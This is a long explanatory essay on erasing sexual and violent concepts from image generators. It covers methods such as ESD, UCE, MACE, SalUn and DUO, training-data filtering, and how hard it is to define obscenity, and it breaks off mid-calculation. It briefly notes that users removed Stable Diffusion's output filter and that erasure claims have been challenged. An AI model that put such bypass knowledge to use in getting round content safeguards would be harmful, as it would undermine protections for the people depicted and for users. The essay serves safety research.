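# Unlearning sexual and violent content in image generators, and the difficulty of defining obscenity

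## How image generators learn sexual and violent content, and what unlearning means

Text-to-image generators turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. Developers train them on enormous collections of pictures from the web, so the models can produce pornography and graphic violence. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to change trained models so that they no longer produce a named concept, such as nudity. They call this concept erasure or machine unlearning, a term borrowed from privacy research. Developers can also remove unwanted pictures before training, or filter prompts and generated images. All of these methods require someone to decide which pictures are unwanted.

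A developer told to make a model forget pornography may have to decide which training images to delete. *Large image datasets* (2020), an audit of the widely used photograph collection ImageNet, shows what such a developer might find. The auditors used a classifier that scored pictures for drawings, hentai, neutral, porn and sexy, and they added up the scores for hentai, porn and sexy. Pictures in the category "bikini, two-piece" had an average combined score of 0.859 out of 1, and the auditors confirmed that 24 of them were voyeur photographs taken on beaches. Under "kimono" they found a picture with exposed genitals, a work of bondage art by the Japanese photographer Nobuyoshi Araki that they thought sat on the fine line between eroticism and pornography.

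Which of these images should be removed depends on the rule. Most of the bikini pictures presumably show nothing worse than people at the seaside. The voyeur shots may show no more skin than the images around them, but they are a problem because nobody asked the people in them. A rule about nudity would cover the Araki photograph and probably miss the voyeur shots. Those would be covered by a rule about consent, but someone would have to trace the Araki's sitter before applying that rule to the photograph.

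Even a developer who has settled all this cannot delete pictures from a finished model as if from a folder, because the model consists of parameters. What those parameters hold depends on how the model works.

### How a diffusion model turns words into a picture

The basic design of Stable Diffusion, the open model on which most erasure research runs its experiments, comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Training starts with a captioned picture. An encoder compresses the picture into a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z$, which keeps what the eye notices and drops imperceptible detail. The training program then mixes random noise into the latent, a little or a lot depending on a randomly chosen step $t$, and a neural network has to predict the noise that went in. Training adjusts the network's parameters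 $\theta$ to make this error small on average:

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise actually added, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and $c$ is the caption in numerical form. The network can separate the noise from the picture only if its parameters encode what pictures with such captions usually look like. A model "learns" nudity in the sense that many captioned nudes have each slightly changed the same parameters.

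Generation runs the other way, starting with pure noise. The network predicts the noise in it, and the program subtracts part of that prediction and repeats. *VISUALERASE* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an erasure paper, uses 50 such steps. A decoder then expands the cleaned latent into a full picture.

The prompt enters through a text encoder, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Inside the network, layers called cross-attention connect those vectors to places in the picture. Each layer computes a table of weights

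$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $Q$ comes from the half-finished picture, $K$ comes from the prompt, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ at location $i$. The layer multiplies this table by a third set of numbers, $V$, also computed from the prompt, so that each location receives a blend of the tokens that match it best. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted these weights for a prompt that mentioned a bear and a bird, and found that the pixels of the bear were tied to the word "bear". They also found that the early steps already fix the layout. When they kept the weights from a picture of a lemon cake and changed only the words, they got other kinds of cake in the same arrangement.

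However, an image generator can produce sexual content even when the prompt doesn't name it. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compares two similar pictures of cars made from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car only where the prompt contained the word. Self-attention, which relates parts of the picture to one another, contributed to the car's features whether or not the prompt mentioned it. The same applies to bodies. When the researchers ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, many of which contain no explicit term, a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the images. Removing the link between the word "nude" and the picture would therefore leave much of the model's ability to produce nudity intact.

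One more piece of machinery matters for what follows. A network trained as above follows its prompt only loosely, and Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a cheap way to tighten its grip. During training they blank out the caption at random, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. During generation they combine the two predictions:

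$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + \alpha\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\,]$$

(Ho and Salimans write the same formula as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$, with $\alpha = 1+w$.) The term in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. Xiang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 7.5, which multiplies the difference by 7.5 and produces pictures that match the prompt more closely but vary somewhat less. Reversing the sign in front of the brackets pushes the picture away from $c$. Gandikota and colleagues base their erasure method on this reversal, and other researchers use it to steer a model while it is generating.

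### Why the training pictures include pornography and violence

The best-documented training set is LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B* that they started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and collected images with alt-text, the short description a page carries for screen readers and search engines. They discarded very small files and very short captions. Then they scored the remaining pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how well a text fits a picture, and removed every English pair that scored below 0.28. This stage removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images.

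That filter measures how well a caption matches its picture, so an explicit picture with an accurately explicit caption scores well. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of CLIP filtering, describes earlier work on this weakness, including hypothetical cases in which a misogynist or racist caption passes while a reasonable one fails. The filter therefore let in pornography along with other material from the web. A separate classifier flagged 3% of LAION-5B, roughly 175 million pictures, as NSFW ("not safe for work"). Schuhmann and colleagues tagged these pictures but left them in, partly to encourage research on curation, and advised against using the dataset in deployed products without careful investigation.

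Violent content entered the training data the same way. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) recounts that after the release of LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, people who tried its search page complained of violent and pornographic results even for harmless queries. The makers of LAION-5B tried to screen out illegal material, but a later audit identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it, and they took the dataset down in December 2023.

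The Stable Diffusion project trained its public model on subsets of LAION-5B. How much of the flagged 3% reaches a model depends on which tags its developer used to filter the data. Schuhmann and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on those tags because the classifiers make mistakes and cultures differ about what is offensive.

### From one person's record to a whole concept

The word "unlearning" comes from a much better-defined problem. In 2015 Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, asked how a system could forget a single training sample. They were concerned with privacy and with security, since an attacker might plant false samples in a malware detector's training data. In an example from their own lab, a member lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The owner's phone kept receiving news about the show even after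 he deleted the search. Cao and Yang proposed rewriting the learning algorithm so that the model depends on a few running totals. The system can then forget a sample by subtracting its share from each total. For one malware detector, this took less than a second, compared with over a day for retraining.

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, gave the idea an exact definition. Their starting point was an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn. Write $D$ for the dataset, $D_{-i}$ for the dataset without record $i$, and $A$ for the training algorithm. An operation $R$ deletes record $i$ if

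$$A(D_{-i}) =_d R(D, A(D), i)$$

The symbol $=_d$ means "has the same probability distribution as", so nobody could tell the resulting model from one trained without the record. Retraining from scratch trivially satisfies the definition, and the only difficulty is the amount of computation it takes. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) likewise treats full retraining as the naive solution that provably works, and looks for a method that needs less computation but still honours the "right to be forgotten" in European data-protection law.

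All of this work depends on the index $i$, which identifies the record to be forgotten. Pornography has no such index. Gandikota and colleagues point out that a model may have learned a concept such as nudity from a great many training pictures, and nobody knows which ones. Without a list of those pictures, the definition of Ginart and colleagues cannot be applied, and researchers have to define forgetting some other way.

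Papers on image generators mostly define unlearning by outputs. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting by two conditions. For every target prompt, the unlearned model's images must have no overlap with the original model's, and for all other prompts, the unlearned model must stay within what the original could produce. Neither condition refers to training data or parameters. Read literally, the first would allow a model to keep producing nudes for a target prompt, as long as none repeated an image from the original model. Liu and colleagues call these conditions conceptual and in practice use classifiers, such as nudity detectors, in their place. What counts as forgotten then depends on what the detector classifies as nudity.

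*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that "unlearning" now refers to two goals, removal and suppression. Removal means ensuring that chosen training data have no influence on a model's parameters, and is usually judged by comparison with a new model trained from scratch without those data. Suppression means making a kind of output less likely, regardless of what the parameters still hold. Achieving one does not guarantee the other. A developer can delete every copy of a phone number, retrain, and still find that the model produces the number, because it has learned the pattern phone numbers follow. Conversely, a filter can keep a picture from users without changing the model.

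Under this division, concept erasure counts as suppression even though it rewrites parameters, because the original training pictures have already shaped the model and nobody has tried to undo their effect picture by picture. Gandikota and colleagues, however, describe their method as removing the concept directly from the model's parameters. The disagreement is partly verbal and partly about the factual question of whether anyone can still get the erased content out of the model.

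### What "pornography" might mean in the instruction

Erasure papers name their target imprecisely. Liu and colleagues found that different groups describe what is essentially one task, removing nudity, as removing "explicit content", "unethical content", "inappropriate concepts" or "NSFW". These labels mean different things, so the developer's instruction could refer to any of several categories.

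| Target | What decides whether a picture belongs |
|---|---|
| Nudity | Exposed body parts, whatever the purpose; a medical illustration counts |
| Pornography | Sexual explicitness meant to arouse; a drawing can qualify |
| Obscenity | A court, under local law (in the United States, the three-part Miller test of 1973) |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | An identifiable person did not agree to the making or the sharing of a sexual or nude image |
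| Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | The sexual imagery is of a child; most countries prohibit it, obscene or not |
| Graphic violence | Visible injury, cruelty or killing, which takes in war photography as well as gore |

The categories overlap, but none fits entirely inside another. Much nudity is not pornography, and most pornography is not legally obscene in the United States. Whether an intimate image is a private keepsake or a crime can depend on who has it. Violence can appear alone or with any of the other categories.

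They also call for different remedies. CSAM and non-consensual images are particular pictures that should not be in a dataset at all, so removal in the strict sense at least makes sense for them. Bogen and colleagues identify both as material of this kind, and add that removing CSAM may be necessary but not sufficient. Nudity and violence are patterns spread across millions of pictures, many of them innocent. Obscenity is a legal judgement that depends on a picture's setting, which a model's parameters do not contain.

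Researchers and developers have taken four positions on how to keep image generators from producing sexual or violent content. Gandikota and colleagues, and many later researchers including Xiang and colleagues, would edit the trained model until it can no longer produce the unwanted concept, which they think makes its weights safe to publish. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit pictures out of the training data and trained again. Others leave the model unchanged and intervene when it is used. The first Stable Diffusion shipped with a filter on its outputs, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes detecting the denoising step at which a picture starts to turn sexual and steering it away from there. Bogen and colleagues doubt that any technique can produce a model that does "everything but X" when nobody can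 define the boundary of X, and they attribute the problem to five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what its methods do.

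## The case for erasing a concept from a trained model

A developer who finds that a finished model produces pornography could delete the explicit pictures and train again, but this is slow and expensive. In *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models*, Wu, Le and colleagues (2024) put the training of one version of Stable Diffusion at about 150,000 GPU-hours on 256 high-end processors, or more than three weeks of continuous running. The developer would have to repeat the training for every problem discovered later. Retraining also doesn't guarantee a clean model. Gandikota and colleagues ran their benchmark on Stable Diffusion 2.0, a model trained on filtered data, and the nudity detector still found exposed body parts in 417 images, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

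Filtering the output takes much less computation. The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced flagged pictures with a black image. But its makers had published both the code and the parameters, so anybody could run the model themselves and delete the filter. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) cites an online tutorial that promised to do this in five seconds.

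Concept erasure changes the model's parameters. The developer edits the model before publishing it, so anyone who downloads it has no separate component to switch off. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but later researchers have challenged this claim.

The case for erasure depends heavily on a model's weights being public. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues favour erasure but grant that filters are effective when users can reach a model only through a company's servers. The company then keeps control of the filter and has less reason to alter the model.

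Lu and colleagues also set out what a successful edit must achieve. The model should stop drawing the target whether a prompt names it or uses a synonym, and it should produce the same pictures as before for unrelated prompts. Researchers have tried several ways to meet these conditions, and each requires someone to define the target.

### Erased Stable Diffusion: steering away from a word

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the 2023 method of Gandikota and colleagues, starts from a statement about probabilities. Let $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ be the probability that the original model generates a picture $x$, and let $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ be the probability that the description $c$ fits that picture. The edited model should satisfy

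$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Pictures that fit the description become rarer relative to pictures that don't, and $\eta$ sets how strong the effect is.

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly. However, the noise that a diffusion model predicts shows in which direction a half-finished picture would become more probable (formally, it is proportional to the gradient of the log-probability). Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Bayes' rule then replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with two things that the model can already predict: the noise with the prompt and the noise without it. This gives a training target for the edited network:

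$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\,[\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\,]$$

The bracket holds the same difference that classifier-free guidance multiplies, but here it has a minus sign in front.

Real predictions contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the original network predicts (1, 0) without a prompt and (3, 1) with the prompt "nudity", so the prompt changes the prediction by (2, 1). With $\eta = 1$ the target is (1, 0) − (2, 1) = (−1, −1), and with $\eta = 3$ it is (−5, −3). The word now moves the picture in the opposite direction from before.

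Guidance during generation then amplifies the reversal, moving the picture further from the word instead of closer to it. With $\alpha = 7.5$, the original model would have used (1, 0) + 7.5 × (2, 1) = (16, 7.5). If the unprompted prediction stays at (1, 0), the edited model uses (1, 0) + 7.5 × (−2, −1) = (−14, −7.5).

Training uses two copies of the model, one of which stays frozen. The other copy generates a half-denoised picture from the prompt "nudity". The frozen copy predicts the noise in this picture with and without the prompt, and the program computes the target from the two predictions. The program then adjusts the unfrozen copy to bring its prediction closer to the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, with one picture at a time. They need no photographs, because the model generates the training pictures.

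*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* adjusts different parameters for different concepts, because only the cross-attention layers depend directly on the words of the prompt. To erase an artist's style, it adjusts only those layers (ESD-x), so that the style disappears only when a prompt names it. To erase nudity, it adjusts everything in the denoising network except those layers (ESD-u), so that nudity disappears even when the prompt doesn't mention it. On the Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) benchmark, ESD-u left 134 images with exposed body parts. Raising the erasure strength, $\eta$, removed more nudity but did more damage to ordinary pictures.

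*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) agrees that Stable Diffusion 1.4 tends to produce harmful images but disputes that fixing this requires changes outside cross-attention. It suggests that ESD may instead be limited by its negative target, since other methods that push away from a concept also struggled to reduce nudity beyond a certain point.

The person who runs ESD chooses the target by typing one word, such as "nudity", and the bracket in the formula contains whatever the original model associates with that word. This saves the developer from defining nudity, but it assumes that the model's association matches what the developer wants removed. ESD may therefore miss explicit images that the model associates only weakly with the word, and degrade innocent ones that it associates strongly with it. Ko, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Alignment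 for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models*, doubt that a single word can cover everything people mean by nudity, given how many ways there are to paraphrase it. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that a single signal works for a narrow target such as Pikachu, but that "sexual" and "violent" take so many visual forms that no single direction inside the model represents all of them.

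### Closed-form editing: solving for new weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training. It relies on the simple way cross-attention processes the prompt. Each layer multiplies a token's vector $c$ by one matrix, $W_k$, to get the token's entry in $K$, and by another, $W_v$, to get its entry in $V$. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues replace these matrices and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

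They begin with two lists. The list $E$ contains concepts to edit, and each concept $c_i$ in it comes with a new output $v_i^*$. The list $P$ contains concepts to preserve. The new matrix $W$ should minimise

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|^2$$

The first sum is small when the edited concepts produce their new outputs, and the second is small when the preserved concepts produce their old ones. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Write $v_k$ for the output that the developer wants from concept $k$, whichever list it is on: the new output for a concept to edit, the old output for a concept to preserve. Setting the derivative to zero then gives the answer in one step:

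$$W = \Big(\sum_{k} v_k\, c_k^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{k} c_k\, c_k^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

Both sums run over the two lists together.

After the edit, an artist's name produces the output that a generic word such as "art" produced before. The word "nudity" produces the old output for an empty prompt, so it has almost no effect on the picture. The calculation takes less than a minute.

A small example shows why the formula includes the second sum. Suppose each token is a vector of two numbers and the old matrix is the single row (2, 0). The word to edit is (1, 0) and a harmless word that resembles it is (1, 1), so both produce an output of 2. The smallest change that makes the edited word produce 0 turns the row into (0, 0), but the harmless word then produces 0 too. If the harmless word is on the preserve list, the formula instead gives the row (0, 2), so the edited word produces 0 and the harmless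 word still produces 2.

TIME, an earlier editing method, had only a general penalty on changing the matrix, which protects every direction equally. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes the model draw more female doctors but may also change how it draws teachers. A preserve list protects only the neighbouring concepts that the developer thinks of. But when two words have nearly the same vector, no matrix can map them to very different outputs without large changes elsewhere, so the formula produces a compromise.

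The developer therefore defines the target with two lists, one of concepts to edit and one of concepts to keep. In one experiment, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues used UCE to edit 20 sensitive concepts from I2P at once, including "nudity", "sexual", "blood", "theft" and "obscene gestures". A list covers more unwanted content than a single word, but the method still depends on prompts for that content using the listed words or words with similar vectors. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* reports that the UCE researchers used ChatGPT to select the concepts to keep. In the UCE researchers' own test, editing "nudity" alone reduced detected nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. They had expected ESD-u to be more aggressive, since UCE can change only what enters through the prompt.

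Lu and colleagues found that an edit that neutralises only the target word would miss traces of it in the vectors for other words, because a text encoder mixes information between tokens. When they replaced the vector for "puppy" in a prompt with the vector for the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy.

MACE (short for "mass concept erasure") first deals with the traces a concept leaves in the other words of a prompt. For the prompt "a photo of the airplane", a least-squares edit like UCE's changes the matrices so that "photo" produces the output it would have produced in "a photo of the sky". The word "airplane" keeps its old output at this stage.

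The second stage removes what the target phrase itself contributes. The program generates eight pictures of the target and uses an image-segmentation tool to mark where it appears. It then trains a small add-on to the matrices, called a LoRA, to reduce attention from those regions to the target's tokens. This training concentrates on the later denoising steps because, in the early ones, a portrait of the actor Paul Walker looks like a portrait of anyone, and changing those steps would also damage images of other people named Paul. Finally, another least-squares calculation merges the add-ons into one set of matrices, so a developer can erase up to 100 concepts at once.

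To erase explicit content, Lu and colleagues targeted the words "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". These words differ in meaning, since a painted nude may not be erotic and a fully dressed couple can be. Using all four widened the instruction from nudity towards sexual content in general, but the researchers tested the result by counting exposed body parts.

The words needed to erase a concept also depend on the model. *Empty SPACE* (2026) presents SPACE, a closed-form method that makes sparser changes to cross-attention than UCE does. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, both methods could erase the general concept with the word "nudity". On larger architectures, SPACE worked better with more specific descriptions. A developer may therefore need to change the words for a new model, even if their idea of what is unwanted has not changed.

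### Unlearning from example images

Other researchers use example pictures to specify what to erase. The training program adds noise to a picture of a naked person and changes how the network removes that noise. The change acts on visible features such as skin and body shape, so developers don't have to anticipate every phrase people might use to ask for a nude, as they do with a method that edits words. In principle, a developer could also supply examples of something that has no agreed name.

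Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, use two sets of pictures, a forget set $D_f$ and a retain set $D_r$. They first look for the parameters that matter most to the forget set. To do this they calculate how sensitive the model's error on those pictures is to each parameter, and mark the parameters whose sensitivity exceeds a threshold $\gamma$:

$$m = \mathbb{1}\big(\,|\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; D_f)| \ge \gamma\,\big)$$

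The usual value of $\gamma$ is the median, so half of the parameters get a 1 and can change, and the rest get a 0 and keep their old values.

The second step teaches the model a wrong association. The program takes a noisy picture of a naked person and compares the network's prediction under the nude prompt $c$ with its prediction under a different prompt $c'$:

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c') - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\|^2 + \beta\,\ell(\theta; D_r)$$

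Reducing the first term trains the network to respond to the nude prompt as it does to the other prompt. The second term is the ordinary training error on the retain set, and keeping it low preserves the model's ability to draw other things.

The independence from words is only partial. Fan and colleagues made their forget set by asking Stable Diffusion for 800 pictures of "a photo of a nude person", and their retain set by asking for 800 of "a photo of a person wearing clothes". Those two prompts determine both sets, and the model fills in everything else, including who the people are and how they pose. The choice also relies on the assumption that a clothed person is the natural opposite of a nude one, which suits photographs of people but is little help with statues, medical drawings or sexual pictures without nudity.

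Fan and colleagues define the forget set as part of the original training data and treat retraining without it as the gold standard. But the 800 nudes they use as a forget set were never in that data, so retraining Stable Diffusion without them would produce the same model. For nudity, the pictures serve as a sample of what the developer dislikes, and the comparison with retraining, which gives "unlearning" its exact meaning, no longer applies.

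All these methods must forget and preserve at the same time, and the two aims often conflict. Wu and colleagues designed EraseDiff to manage the conflict. At each round the program makes a temporary copy of the model and trains it only to forget, to see how far a few such steps can get. Let $g$ be the gap between the current model's forgetting error and the error of that copy. The program then updates the real model in the direction

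$$\delta = \nabla L_r + \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{a - \nabla g \cdot \nabla L_r}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right\}$$

where $L_r$ is the error on the retain set and $a$ is the least progress on forgetting that the program will accept. If the ordinary preserving step already makes that much progress, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise the program adds just enough of the forgetting direction. On small diffusion models, EraseDiff ran about twice as fast as SalUn. It makes the same assumption about its target as SalUn does, namely that the supplied pictures represent the concept well.

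The restricted-gradient method of Ko and colleagues tackles the same conflict more directly. Training lowers an error by moving the parameters against its gradient, and the usual approach adds the two gradients. If the gradient for preserving is (2, 0) and the gradient for forgetting is (−1, 1), their sum is (1, 1). A small step against this sum reduces the preserving error but leaves the forgetting error unchanged, because (1, 1) is at right angles to (−1, 1). Ko and colleagues first remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other. This leaves (1, 1) for preserving and (0, 1) for forgetting, which add up to (1, 2). A small step against this new sum reduces both errors. The procedure was already known in multi-task learning as "gradient surgery"; Ko and colleagues added a proof of which objective it optimises and applied it to unlearning.

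To make the examples more varied, a language model writes many prompts that involve nudity, then rewrites each one without it, and the image generator turns both lists into pictures. The resulting sets contain 800 images each and cover many activities, places and moods. But what counts as a reference to nudity now depends on the language model, both when it writes the first list and when it rewrites it.

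Matched pairs of pictures can specify more precisely what to forget. If the forget set shows naked people on beaches, the pictures alone don't determine whether the model should forget the people or the beaches. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) address this in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* with a method called DUO. They add noise to an unsafe picture and have the model remove it under a harmless prompt, which gives a safe picture with much the same composition. Training then treats the safe picture in each pair as preferred, so that the model's denoising, compared with the original model's, improves more on the safe picture than on the unsafe one. Since the two pictures share a background, most of the training signal comes from the difference between them. An extra term in the training objective keeps the model's other outputs close to the original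 model's.

In DUO, the developer specifies what to remove by pairing an unwanted picture with an acceptable version of it. This is probably the most precise instruction among the methods that change parameters, but someone still has to decide what makes the second version acceptable. Covering a nude figure with a swimsuit sets a different rule from covering it from neck to ankle. The method also assumes that an acceptable version exists, but changing the clothing would not fix a photograph whose only fault is that its subject never agreed to it.

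### Switching off internal features

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) try to show developers what an edit changes inside the network, which neither words nor example pictures do. They record the network's internal activations at many denoising steps and train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, on them. The autoencoder turns each activation into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the few nonzero ones. Because so few features are active at once, many of them correspond to something a person can recognise.

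To erase a concept, the researchers look for features that respond much more strongly to pictures with the concept than to pictures without it. The autoencoder runs inside the model during generation, and whenever one of these features becomes active, the program multiplies it by a negative number before rebuilding the activation. In their experiments, this suppressed nudity on the I2P prompts, and a single autoencoder could work for several concepts.

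The researchers still use labelled examples to select features, so somebody has already decided which pictures show the concept. The method also assumes that a few features represent the concept and little else. But a developer can inspect those features, and might notice that a supposed nudity feature also responds to bare arms.

However, SAeUron does not change the model's original weights, so a user who downloads the model can leave out the autoencoder, just as earlier users could delete the filter. It therefore lacks the advantage that Gandikota and colleagues claimed for erasure, unless the developer finds a way to write its effect into the weights.

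### What the first nudity tests measured

For the first few years, researchers compared erasure methods mainly by running I2P prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counting exposed body parts with NudeNet, an open nudity detector. NudeNet's mistakes affect all of the counts. Three of the papers give totals for the original model, for ESD-u and for the newest method at the time.

| Paper | What the total counts | Original model | After ESD-u | After the paper's own method |
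|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | Images with exposed body parts, 4,703 prompts | 796 | 134 | 134 (ESD-u) |
| Lu and colleagues | Detected body parts, 4,703 prompts | 743 | 123 | 111 (MACE) |
| Ko and colleagues | Detected body parts, 853 prompts | 598 | 48 | 0 (restricted gradient) |

Lu and colleagues also counted 182 body parts after UCE and 315 after ESD-x. In the test by Ko and colleagues, SalUn left 3.

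The totals show rapid progress on this test, but they are not directly comparable across papers. Lu and colleagues count armpits and feet, and feet alone account for 39 of the 111 detections left after MACE. Ko and colleagues first selected the 853 prompts with a non-zero nudity rating. Results also vary for the same method. ESD-u reduced nudity by 83% in the first two papers and by 92% in the third, while the UCE researchers measured 64%. A difference of a few percentage points between methods from different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

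A low count of nudity detections can also mean that a model no longer follows its prompts closely. Ko and colleagues noticed that SalUn often drew men or plain walls, both for prompts about nudity and for harmless ones, and they suspect that its 3 detections partly reflect overfitting to a narrow set of examples. Their own method had no detections and stayed much closer to its prompts, which makes its result more impressive. But I2P consists of prompts from ordinary users, so the result doesn't show what a determined attacker could obtain.

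### Extending erasure to newer architectures

Most of this work assumes a model like Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates a picture in dozens of similar denoising steps. Developers have since built models that work differently, and researchers have had to adapt the methods.

Some newer diffusion models need only a few steps to generate an image because their makers trained them to imitate a slower model. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the preference approach, which DUO also uses, to such models, including SD-Turbo. Its method, CePU, reduced NudeNet detections more than competing methods did on several sets of hostile prompts kept out of training. How much nudity it removes depends on a setting that trades erasure against fidelity to the original pictures.

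Autoregressive models differ more radically because they have no denoising steps and instead build a picture by predicting a sequence of tokens, much as a language model predicts words. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE cannot run on them because its training depends on a diffusion model's denoising schedule, but UCE can because it needs only a matrix that processes the prompt.

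In *SACE*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Infinity-8B, an autoregressive model that predicts a whole picture at low resolution and then refines it at larger and larger scales. When they applied diffusion-based erasure at every scale, the pictures became incoherent. They then measured each scale's attention to the word "nude". Nearly all of it was at the first scale, where one token represents the entire picture. At later scales, where the model mostly adds texture, the attention dropped to about a ten-thousandth of that level.

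SACE therefore edits only the first scale. The researchers write pairs of prompts, one with nudity and one without, and train the model to move its output for the first towards its output for the second. That alone would make the model's choice of tokens nearly random, which produces blurred, broken pictures. A second term in the training objective penalises this randomness when it passes a limit, and a third keeps the output for harmless prompts unchanged. As with DUO, the developer defines what to erase by writing down what should replace it.

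Yang and colleagues had 200 people judge 100 pictures from each version of the model. The participants saw nudity in 97.7% of judgements for the original and in 17.5% after SACE. UCE, restricted to the first scale, left 51.7%. The team also rebuilt S-VARE, an earlier erasure method for Infinity whose code its makers had not released, and found that 80.9% remained. (Another early method, EAR, targets a different autoregressive model, Janus-Pro.)

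ESD-u removed far more nudity than ESD-x on Stable Diffusion, but the order reversed on Infinity. With both limited to the first scale, ESD-x brought the rate down to 7.2%, though it badly damaged image quality, while ESD-u left the rate at 81.7%. NudeNet detected more exposed body parts after ESD-u than before it. This gives some support to the earlier doubts about training outside cross-attention, although Infinity differs too much from Stable Diffusion to settle that dispute. A developer who changes architecture therefore has to find out again where in the network the prompt takes effect before choosing what to edit.

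## The case for removing images before training, and the problem of finding them

A developer who removes unwanted pictures before training largely avoids refitting an erasure method to each new architecture, because the filter acts only on the dataset. Filtering also meets the strict definition of unlearning, since a picture that was never in the training data has had no influence on the parameters. Bogen and colleagues doubt much of what people expect from unlearning, but they accept this part of the argument because a dataset works much like a database, and anyone can delete an entry from it.

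Removing images before training looks especially attractive for models with open weights. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) describes changes made during training as more durable than safeguards that users can remove.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes an early success by Nichol and colleagues, who removed pictures of people from their training data and found that no prompt they tried would make the model draw a person. Such a model is of little use for making pornography, portraits or street scenes. To remove only the pornography, a developer first has to find it in the training data.

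### How a filter scores a picture

Nobody can look through billions of pictures by hand, so developers use a detector. LAION's, for example, takes the list of numbers with which CLIP summarises a picture and returns a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the picture is unsafe. The developer chooses a threshold $\tau$ and keeps only the pictures that score below it:

$$D_{\text{kept}} = \{x \in D : s(x) < \tau\}$$

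A lower threshold discards more. Pictures that score near 0 or 1 cause little argument, and the threshold decides the rest. *Haste Makes Waste?*, a paper on fast image generators, shows how a developer might choose it. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) uses 0.2, calls this conservative, and notes that more than 90% of LAION-Pop, a curated subset of LAION-5B, scores lower. The same number can mean something quite different with another detector. Friedrich and colleagues drew 1.5 million web photographs from a collection called MONET, which comes with its own safety scores. None of the photographs scored above 0.5, yet at least one of the team's four detectors flagged 91,466 of them, or 6.1%. (Those detectors look for more than sexual content.)

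Even a good filter makes a great many mistakes at this scale. Take 1 billion pictures, of which 3% are explicit, and suppose that a filter catches 95% of the explicit ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It then misses

$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.03 \times 0.05 = 1.5 \text{ million}$$

explicit pictures and discards

$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.97 \times 0.02 = 19.4 \text{ million}$$

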